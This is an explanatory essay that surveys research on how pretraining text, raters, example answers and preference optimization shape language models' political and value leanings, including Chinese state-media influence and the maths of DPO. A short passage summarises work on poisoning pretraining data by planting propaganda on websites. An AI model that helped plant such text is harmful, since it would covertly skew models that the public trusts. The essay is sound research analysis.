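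False alarms could have the opposite effect. About 94% of the documents in the Dolma 3 sample got the neutral label, so even a low error rate among neutral documents would matter. If the method wrongly labelled 1% of them as left-leaning, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the documents it counted as left-leaning, and removing them would lower the ratio from 1.77 to about 1.3. On the news articles, the method gave 14% of the neutral ones a political label. The rate must be much lower for Dolma 3, where most documents aren't about politics, but the researchers' second test, on documents from Olmo's own training text, left out neutral documents and so doesn't measure this rate. The labelling instructions may have made such errors more likely on the left-leaning side. They gave "death tax" as an example of right-leaning language and "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language,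 although "estate tax" is the tax's official name.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted which news outlets the documents came from. Among documents from 94 popular American news sites, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the corpus. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were classified as left-leaning, so taking the same number of articles from every site would have produced nearly the same result. The check supports the direction of the imbalance and suggests that it comes mostly from American online news itself, but it provides little evidence about whether 1.77 is the right figure.

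### Comparing the text with the models' answers

A lopsided corpus need not produce a lopsided model, so Ceron and colleagues compared the two on eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and environmental protection. For each issue, another language model judged which documents supported the policy and which opposed it. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the stance of the text is

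(S − O) / (S + O),

which runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). In the sample from RefinedWeb, 234 documents supported restricting migration and 280 opposed it, a stance of −0.09. So about 54% of the documents that took a side were against restrictions, a milder lean than the invented six in ten used earlier to illustrate pretraining. On expanding environmental protection the count was 839 to 217, a stance of 0.59.

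The study tested the models on 239 statements from online voting guides in seven European countries. Each statement had six wordings, and each wording was combined with 12 sets of instructions. Sampling every combination 30 times gave 2,160 answers per statement. This addresses many of the complaints that answers change with the wording, but not the complaint that few people ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a statement.

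Models were generally more favourable towards issues on which their training text was more favourable. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the stances of the text and the model had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

That correlation is high, but it is based on only eight points per pairing. For Falcon 2, the correlation was also 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Five of the seven pairings involved versions of Olmo 3. The eight issues are also not really independent evidence, since writers who favour more welfare spending often favour more environmental protection.

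A bigger problem is that the pretraining corpora are so similar. The average correlation between the stances of two corpora was 0.96, so Falcon 2's answers would probably correlate almost as well with Olmo 3's corpus, which Falcon 2 was not trained on. This makes it very hard to show that a model's opinions came from its own corpus in particular. The correlation also doesn't measure whether a model is further left or right overall than its training text. A model could be well to the left of that text by the same amount on all eight issues and still have a correlation of 1.

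Ceron and colleagues say they found an association, not a cause. The timing is better evidence than this correlation, because Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished assistant, though more weakly. A lean that exists before post-training must come almost entirely from the pretraining text.

To show how much the balance of a corpus matters, researchers would have to change the balance, retrain the model from scratch and compare the results. Waight and colleagues considered this too expensive to do with many large models, so they ran a smaller experiment along with five other studies, all concerned with text whose origin they could trace.

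### Chinese state media in the corpus

China's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as news. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 such articles with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users "Xi Jinping Thought", and called the collection state-coordinated media. They then searched for it in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web pages. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold and judged that at least 85% involved copying.

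About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. A similar search for text from Chinese Wikipedia found only a twelfth as many. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites. A developer that blocked those sites would still take in most of the material, because people had copied it to many other sites.

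OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers looked for signs of memorization in their models. They took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave a model the first ten words and checked whether it supplied the rest. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the test on current models in 2026 and found much higher rates.

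Finding the text in a corpus, or in a model's memory, doesn't show that it affects the model's opinions. To test whether it does, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. One copy got scripted news, another got unscripted articles from Chinese newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, and a third got ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then received the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English, and answered 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer, so a result of 50% would mean no change.

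After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of Chinese text also made its answers more favourable, but by less, so some of the effect comes from Chinese writing in general and some from the state's scripts. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on scripted news called China a democratic country when asked "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the copy trained on web pages said it was an autocracy.

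This is the only one of the six studies that shows training text causing a political change in a model. It probably overstates the effect in a commercial model, because Llama 2 was trained on the articles last, when new text has the most influence, and its training included little other Chinese text to offset them. The 80% also measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

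### From the experiment to commercial models

If commercial models learned from the same material, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer originally given in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce.

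When a language model judged the answers, the gap was wider for larger models. Claude Opus was more favourable in Chinese 88% of the time, compared with 69% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The gap also appeared when the researchers used 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they do not show why. People who write in Chinese might think better of their government than people who write in English, even if nobody had sent scripts to newspapers.

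The last study therefore looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press was, the more often GPT and Claude models described its government and leaders more favourably in the national language than in English. The researchers mostly did not find this pattern when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, although languages from countries with less press freedom did produce somewhat warmer answers about China. The pattern is therefore probably not due to some languages producing warmer answers about everything. When Messing repeated the study with current models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 across 38 countries.

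Still, countries without a free press differ from other countries in many ways. Some have less text online, and in some, critics are afraid to write. That fear also results from state control, but it removes criticism from the corpus rather than adding scripts to it, and a correlation across countries can't separate the two effects.

Waight and colleagues concede that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. They seem right that this influence exists, though its size in commercial models is much less certain. State control of the media is also clearly not the only influence, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered 99% of the prompts more favourably to China than GPT-4o did, whether the prompts were in Chinese or English. DeepSeek may have used more Chinese text, but its post-training could matter as well, since other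 researchers have found that models' national preferences arise mainly at that stage.

### Values that somebody else chose

In the Chinese case, part of the skew comes from text that the Publicity Department wrote to persuade newspaper readers, although defenders of developers say that nobody wrote an unchosen skew into the model. Waight and colleagues believe that the department's effect on language models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic decided that their models should be more favorable to the Communist Party in Chinese. The value is unchosen in the sense that matters for the developer, even though a government promoted it on purpose.

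A developer that trains on the web without adjusting the mix gives an advantage to whoever has published the most text and made it easiest to copy, which makes it harder to treat an unchosen value as a harmless accident. State media have money to publish and are often free to read, while many independent newspapers put their articles behind paywalls. Some newspapers, such as the New York Times, have sued to keep AI companies from using their work without payment. A developer that respected all of these objections could end up with a larger share of propaganda in its corpus.

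Chatbot users also can't see who published the claims they read. Someone who reads an article on a government website can see its publisher and discount it accordingly, but may take the same claims in a chatbot's answer for the model's neutral summary.

This does not support critics who say that developers impose their own outlook, though, because the outlook is somebody else's and was already in the text when the developer obtained it. Critics can still say that the developer should have checked the text. Outside influence is also not always unwelcome. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities influence models in much the same way, and most people would want a model to repeat the schedule that their country recommends.

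Others could deliberately plant text in a corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, showed that attackers could do this through the public discussion features of websites they don't control. They also developed a way to estimate how much of the planted text would survive the collection and filtering of web pages. If campaigners planted text this way to spread a view on immigration, they would intend the resulting skew, but the developer would not know about it.

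It isn't clear how much such a campaign could change a large model. Feng and colleagues could not make RoBERTa extreme by adding more partisan text, but they warned that a malicious attempt might still succeed. Developers can defend themselves to some extent, since Waight and colleagues searched almost 190 million documents for traces of state media. But Waight and colleagues had a collection of the scripts, and a developer would not have one for a campaign it didn't know about.

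## What raters and post-training data contribute

Because developers choose the raters and example answers they use, post-training could matter more than anything in the pretraining corpus to the dispute over whether developers impose values on models.

### The contractors behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail one of OpenAI's rater pools, which helped turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Their work included writing example answers and ranking models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, nearly all in English.

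Candidates first took a test in which they flagged sensitive passages, including political ones, and ranked answers by quality. The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with them roughly 75% of the time or more. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could recognize. OpenAI could not legally select contractors by demographic group.

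Nineteen contractors later answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and almost 90% had a degree. The survey results don't cover politics or religion. OpenAI's raters for an earlier project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be white and American, so one company's pool of raters can change a lot in two years.

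Only about three of the 19 raters who responded to the survey were American, so the liberal lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's human-feedback models does not show that American liberals rated the answers. Raters in Manila or Dhaka may have held similar views or rewarded what they thought an American company wanted, or the lean may not have come from the raters at all.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the contractors' preferences and also their own, because they wrote the contractors' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers also had an influence, since their prompts supplied most of the training tasks, and the first people on the customer waiting list were OpenAI employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

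*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between using raters to extend the developer's own judgment, to provide evidence, and to exercise authority of their own. InstructGPT's raters seem mostly to have extended the developer's judgment. If a company picks raters partly because they agree with its staff, it has partly chosen the values they pass on, even if nobody discussed specific issues such as immigration.

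The choice of these 40 raters may not have mattered much for ordinary tasks. A second group, which OpenAI hired without the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. But most of the prompts asked for things like stories, ideas and summaries, so the averages would hardly reflect any disagreement among raters about subjects like abortion.

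### Different people prefer different models

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to find such disagreement. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models, and asked them to have some conversations about their values or something controversial. Participants opened each conversation with a message and rated replies from up to four models on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

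The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Models chosen by panels of American men tended to suit the American sample less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white Americans did at least as well as representative panels for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white, so an average can hide a loss to a minority. Even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the four on offer.

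These results show that people reward different things, but not that their ratings change a model's opinions. Participants compared finished models and may have liked one for the length of its responses or because it refused less often. They all spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

A more direct test is to train separate models on different groups' ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025). They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender. Each group rated replies from the same pool and contributed the same number of ratings. Across seven models, training on women's ratings instead of men's made replies about 3.5 percentage points less toxic. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives'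 made them about 5 points more "emotionally aware".

The choice of raters matters, though in this experiment it mattered less than how the researchers handled disagreement among them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 24 points, while using the majority rating reduced it by about 16. The study did not measure political opinions, so it does not show whether conservative raters would produce a more conservative assistant.

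Some ratings may not express anyone's preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in one direction, so hiring more raters would not necessarily cancel it out. A model could therefore learn a value that neither the developer nor the raters hold.

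### Models as raters

Much less is publicly known about the people who rate today's commercial models, and many ratings now come from other models instead. Bhatia and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets often consist of answers written by models and scored by other models.

It is unclear whose views these judges represent. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no general tendency for models to side with one demographic group. The models agreed less with white annotators in one dataset and more in another. But within a dataset, different models mostly agreed with the same groups, so using a second model as a judge may not bring in a different view.

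If a developer's rater pool lacks Black women, for example, telling a model to imitate them is a poor substitute for hiring them. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that instructions to rate as a member of a given group pushed ratings up or down in ways that had no reliable connection to the group. The instructions improved ratings of politeness, which the models had scored too low without them, but often made ratings of offensiveness worse.

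### What example answers teach

Bhatia and colleagues trained the same four small base models on example answers from either WildChat or Alpaca and tested them at intervals on 550 questions drawn from PRISM. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability that the smallest Llama model's answer was neutral by 0.38, with most of that change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly affected neutrality but raised the probability of a pro-immigration answer by 0.15.

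The models had largely copied their examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples supported whatever the topic was. When the researchers looked at 500 of the neutral conversations, 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers. The new models had picked up GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to answer. Alpaca's support may just be agreeableness. It is not simply left-wing, since the topics include religion and the death penalty as well as LGBTQ rights.

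The base models were the same, so the examples must have caused the difference. This is evidence about the data rather than the raters, because OpenAI's models wrote the answers in both collections. Human raters influenced those answers only indirectly, by having shaped the older models that wrote them.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization with two standard preference datasets and concluded that it changed the models' values very little. They found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed more in length or tone. If both answers favour more immigration, a rater who wants less cannot express that view by choosing between them.

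Some of the shifts they measured were too large to call "very little." One algorithm, SimPO, raised support for immigration by 0.18 and for action on climate change by 0.27, both larger than the shift Alpaca caused on immigration. The choice of algorithm mattered even more when the researchers built a collection of paired answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the pro-immigration answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised support by 0.53, while PPO, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, left it unchanged. A developer would normally choose between these algorithms on technical grounds, without considering how much of the raters' politics each one passes on to the model.

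Other studies also suggest that preference data can change a model's values when the paired answers differ in ways relevant to those values. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested two versions of Olmo. In one, a preference for harmless options barely changed during SFT, then jumped during preference optimization on comparisons of chat replies. The other version was trained on comparisons of strong and weak reasoning and never acquired the preference.

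Training examples can shift a model's political answers without mentioning politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers differed substantially from the original model's, but usually in similar ways, with no clear lean to the left or right. Counting political documents would miss this kind of influence. Ceron and colleagues made such a count for the SFT data of Olmo 2 and found almost 12 left-leaning examples for every right-leaning one.

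### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the chat models their developers made from them. They described invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft after it crossed the border, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and asked which had acted *less* justifiably. The main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

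They scored each model by the log-odds of its favouring China,

log(P(China) / P(other country)),

so 0 means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, and the chat version scored +2.91, which is odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western chat models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, were less favourable to China than their base versions. Three of the four Chinese ones were more favourable. The exception was Yi, from the company 01.AI, which moved slightly against China.

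Six of seven models therefore shifted towards their developer's side, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight (p = 0.125). One of the six, GLM from the Chinese company Zhipu, is doubtful because its base version leaned strongly against China, unlike the other base models, and Bladon and Bent suspect that it had already received some instruction training. Without GLM, the count is five of six, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts as well as their direction gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032), but Qwen's shift was by far the largest.

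Qwen was also the only model that ended up clearly favouring China, but that result depends on the format. When it had to explain its reasoning before choosing, its score fell to +0.84, and it sided with China in only about half of its answers. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is weak evidence of its preferences. All seven models were small, and the scenarios left out Taiwan, Hong Kong and other subjects on which Chinese companies are most likely to have firm rules.

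The paper's title blames "the humans", but the study includes no raters. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimization, or tell whether the change was a deliberate policy or a side effect of training for something else. The results are evidence that something in post-training changed these answers, at least for Qwen, but not that Chinese raters preferred China.

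### Reward models with leanings of their own

A political lean in a reward model may be weak evidence about the raters, even though reward models are supposed to represent what raters want. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt such evidence in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

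The researchers then trained 12 reward models only to score true statements above false ones, using material such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the few political examples they found. Eleven of the 12 still scored the left-leaning statements higher, although nobody had expressed a political preference in that training data. A left-leaning reward model is therefore weak evidence that its raters lean left.

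One explanation is that the left-leaning statements were more often true. That could apply to climate change, where the lean was among the strongest, but it is less plausible for labour unions, where the lean was also strong and much of the dispute is about values. On taxes, the models preferred the right-leaning statements. Another possible explanation is that false statements and right-leaning ones happened to use similar wording. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a very simple model that learned only from short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on one of the four sets of facts but not on the other three. GPT-3.5 may also have written better arguments for the left.

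The lean could also have come from the base model. All 12 reward models started from versions of Pythia, and Ceron and colleagues found that Pythia's training corpus leaned left. Pythia may already have associated left-leaning statements with reliable writing before it was trained on any of the facts. Fulay and colleagues left the question open, but later work makes this explanation more plausible.

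*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a reward model on each with the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". Across ten public reward models, those built on Llama broadly favoured words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the base models.

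They also trained their own reward models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but then stopped closing. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close either model's gap with Qwen. The results cover one-word answers, not political positions, but they show that what a reward model learns from its raters depends partly on its base model.

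### Weighing the corpus against post-training

Values differed when Christian and colleagues changed the base model but kept the same preference data, and also when Bhatia and colleagues changed the example answers but kept the same base model, so neither pretraining nor post-training can be the whole explanation. Comparing base models with chat models, as Bladon and Bent did, measures the effect of everything the developer did after pretraining, but only if the test works equally well on both.

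A score near zero on a test that asks for "A" or "B" probably doesn't show that a base model has no preference. The bare choice gives the model few clues about which of many writers to imitate, and base models gave near-random answers to the surveys Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried. Qwen's base model might therefore score close to zero on China and still favour it in a longer text. Bladon and Bent reply that the same test found a clear preference in Qwen's chat model. That shows the test can detect a preference in a model trained to answer questions, but not that it would detect one in a base model, and they accept that such hidden leanings are possible.

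Ceron and colleagues and Waight and colleagues found leanings that come from pretraining text, but they did not measure how much of a commercial assistant's lean comes from that text. To find out, researchers would have to train base models on deliberately different corpora, train copies of each on several sets of post-training data, and compare their written answers. Even then, there might be no fixed percentage to report, because the effect of the post-training data could depend on the base model's leanings.

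So far, there is strong evidence that post-training data can change a default answer, at least in small models. There is much less evidence about the influence of the raters themselves. PRISM shows that raters' preferences differ, but only Ali and colleagues varied the raters while keeping the rest of the training as similar as possible. They found modest effects on toxicity and emotional awareness. The claim that an assistant has its raters' politics is plausible but not established.

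Critics have a stronger case when they say that the developer could have checked its example answers. The Alpaca training set that shifted a model's answers on immigration had fewer than 47,000 examples, and only some of those touched on disputed topics. A small team could read those in a few weeks, but nobody could read the trillions of words in a pretraining corpus.

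## Whether training for obedience removes inherited values

The mathematics of preference optimization gives little reason to expect that a model rewarded only for doing what users ask will gradually lose any political lean it picked up earlier.

### What perfect training would do

Christian and colleagues give the result that perfect preference optimization would reach, with the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

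π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible answer. The starting model gives that answer with probability π_base(y|x), the trained model gives it with probability π(y|x), and r(x, y) is its reward. The weaker the penalty for drifting, the larger β is. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still add up to 1. Despite the label "base", the starting model has usually been through SFT already.)

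For two answers, A and B, the formula becomes a sum:

ln(π(A)/π(B)) = ln(π_base(A)/π_base(B)) + β(r_A − r_B).

Training takes the log-odds that the model started with and adds the difference in reward, multiplied by β.

Suppose a user asks for a paragraph on whether immigration should be reduced. The starting model argues against a reduction (A) 75% of the time and for one (B) 25% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. Both paragraphs follow the instruction equally well, so a reward for obedience alone is the same for both, and the split stays at 75 to 25. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that equal rewards preserve the starting odds at any strength of the KL penalty. To even out the split, B needs a higher reward than A, by enough that β(r_B − r_A) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

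Obedience training can also make a model's lean more visible without changing the odds between the two sides. Suppose the starting model, when asked about reducing immigration, argues against it 30% of the time, argues for it 10% of the time, and writes something useless, such as a list of further questions, the other 60%. Training removes the useless text, and the model now argues against it 75% of the time and for it 25%. The odds are still 3 to 1, but two and a half times as many users read an argument against reducing immigration.

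If the rewards differ even slightly, the strength of the penalty starts to matter. This table shows how often the model would write A after training from the 75–25 split, where the penalty weight is 1/β:

| Rewards | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 75% |
| B earns 0.1 more | 52% | 0.01% |
| A earns 0.1 more | 89% | over 99.99% |

GX-Chen and colleagues say that penalty weights as low as 0.001 are common. With a penalty that weak, the model's earlier leaning has little effect, and its answer depends almost entirely on which one the reward happens to favour.

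They also propose giving the rarer of two good answers a bonus that exactly cancels its disadvantage. In the example, B's bonus would be 1.10 times the penalty weight. A developer who does this has decided that A and B are equally good and that users should get each half the time. That decision may be sensible, but it makes the resulting balance a chosen value.

### Where real training departs from the formula

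In practice, rewards depend on more than whether the model obeyed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that raters are swayed by an answer's opening words, its length and whether it flatters the user, and that these biases pass easily to the finished model. If the model's drafts arguing against reducing immigration happened to be longer than those arguing for it, they could earn more reward because of their length.

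A bias towards the familiar is more worrying, because it tends to reinforce whatever the model already does. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to prefer the answers that base models consider more probable, even among equally correct answers, and that collecting more ratings does not solve the problem. If familiarity gave A an advantage of 1.10 in the formula, the split would go from 75–25 to 90–10. It is less clear that this happens with political positions, because a rater who wants less immigration may well find arguments for reducing it more familiar, whatever the model writes most often.

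Training also tends to narrow a model's answers more than the formula implies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing reward itself drives a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only counteracts this. In experiments with very simple models, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model that cannot represent the ideal mix of answers collapses onto a few of them when the penalty is weak.

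*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that these models can describe how opinion divides but cannot reproduce that division over repeated answers, and attributes the failure to training in following instructions. An assistant might therefore correctly describe a 75 to 25 split on a question and still give the majority's answer nearly every time. This would be consistent with text-davinci-003, which put over 99% of its probability on one option for most survey questions.

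SFT trains a model to imitate examples rather than maximize a reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it can make a model's answers more or less varied, so that their variety is closer to that of the examples. SFT on examples that are evenly split on immigration should therefore move the model's answers towards an even split, but examples that never mention immigration don't have this direct effect.

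### Reward models that start with a lean

In the worked example, the lean came only from the starting model. It can also come from the reward, because developers build reward models from language models. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favour different words, which is evidence of this.

Christian and colleagues gave ten public reward models 54 wordings of a question about the best or worst thing in the world, and compared how highly each model scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to study two kinds of values. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "family". The Llama models favored agency and the Gemma models favored communion. These preferences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models were not simply giving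 certain words high scores regardless of the question.

The difference between the Llama and Gemma models was moderate. Of the ten words that the Llama models scored highest, an average of 3.7 were about communion, such as love and friendship, and 2.3 were about agency, such as freedom. For the Gemma models, the figures were 5 and 0. The Llama models put more weight on agency only relative to the Gemma models, since their own top ten still had more words about communion.

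About 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap in the researchers' own reward models, but a clear gap remained in another team's models after more than 630,000. The other team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and this method may have preserved its values too, so the remaining gap does not show that more data stops helping.

The researchers' own models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, but their small size probably does not explain the result. When Christian and colleagues compared finished Llama and Gemma models of up to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" did better with Llama and "Love" with Gemma in all 21 pairs, and the gap mostly grew with size. Some of the gap in the researchers' own models may come from Meta's and Google's post-training, because the researchers started from versions of Llama and Gemma that the companies had already post-trained.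 However, the purely pretrained versions differed in the same way.

Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with whole answers about immigration. If it does, a developer that builds its assistant and its reward model on the same base model counts that base model's lean twice, once through the assistant and once through the reward model.

### Swapping the instructions between models

A more direct way to test whether instruction training overrides earlier tendencies is to give different base models the same instruction data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B, using two collections of instructions, one made up of more than 1,000 language tasks and the other of conversations. They trained each model on each collection three times and tested it for 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, which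 makes people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

Models built on the same base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. On a measure where 0 means groups overlap and 1 means they separate perfectly, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so even the base model left most of the variation unexplained. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

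These are errors of reasoning, not political opinions, and nobody had selected the instruction data to correct them. The study is good evidence that general instruction training does not remove tendencies the instructions don't address, but weak evidence about instructions that do address them, since Bhatia and colleagues changed models' answers on immigration just by choosing a different set of examples.

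### Training on eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled how one-sided the training examples were. They took 460 OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers differ. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans; college graduates and people with at most a high school education; and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each to make training data and kept the other half for testing. The share of training answers from the first group in each pair ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

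The researchers trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths. All five began with supervised fine-tuning. One ended there, and the other four added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and rewards those that match a target.

On questions covered in training, the models generally became more one-sided than their data. For example, SFT on the answers of Democrats and Republicans left Llama an average of about 14 percentage points further from an even split than its training mixture. Adding DPO increased this gap to 18 points, while DPO followed by GRPO reduced it to almost zero. Across all combinations of model, pair of groups and training path, 44 of 45 averages were at least slightly more one-sided than the training data.

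The scoring exaggerates this amplification because it counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that faithfully copied a 60–40 mixture would give the Democratic answer a probability of 60%, but it would be scored as if it always gave that answer. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, the amplification shrank, especially for SFT, but did not disappear.

That check can also exaggerate the effect. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy, a model with a 60% chance of supporting it gets the highest possible score for agreeing with Democrats. So the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

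Two other results limit the finding. On questions that the training did not cover, the models moved towards the majority in the data, but not as far as the mixture leaned. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers followed the mixture fairly closely. Assistants that reason before they reply may therefore amplify the data's lean less, though they still learn it.

### Undoing a lean with balanced data

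Liu and colleagues then tried to remove preferences that a model already had. They used supervised fine-tuning to make eleven versions of Llama, which sided with Democrats anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. They trained each version further on every mixture.

A second round of SFT brought all eleven models to an even split when between 40% and 60% of the new examples were Democratic answers, however far each model had leaned before. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. It brought strongly partisan models back to an even split only when a clear majority of the examples came from the other side.

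This happens because DPO in effect treats the log-odds of winning a comparison as the difference in reward. If A and B each win half the comparisons, that difference is zero, and the model keeps its original preference, just as it does under a reward for obedience. Assuming perfect training and the penalty weight of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used, B would have to win about 53% of comparisons to even out a 75–25 split in A's favor, and about 80% if the model prefers A by a million to one. Comparisons that look fair to a developer may therefore leave a strong preference almost unchanged.

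Combining DPO and GRPO preserved even more of the models' earlier preferences. After SFT, DPO and GRPO in that order, four of eleven Llama versions, five of eleven Qwen versions and eight of eleven OLMo versions could not reach an even split with any final mixture. Those models had gone through two rounds of one-sided training before the final round, which alone may have made their preferences harder to shift. GRPO is also poorly suited to shifting a model that always writes A, because it learns from differences in reward among the model's own answers, and such a model never produces a B to reward.

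Balanced SFT is therefore a remedy, at least for small models on questions that the examples cover. But it means training a model on opinions. A developer has to know which questions are skewed and decide what counts as balance.

### Opinions passed on through maths problems

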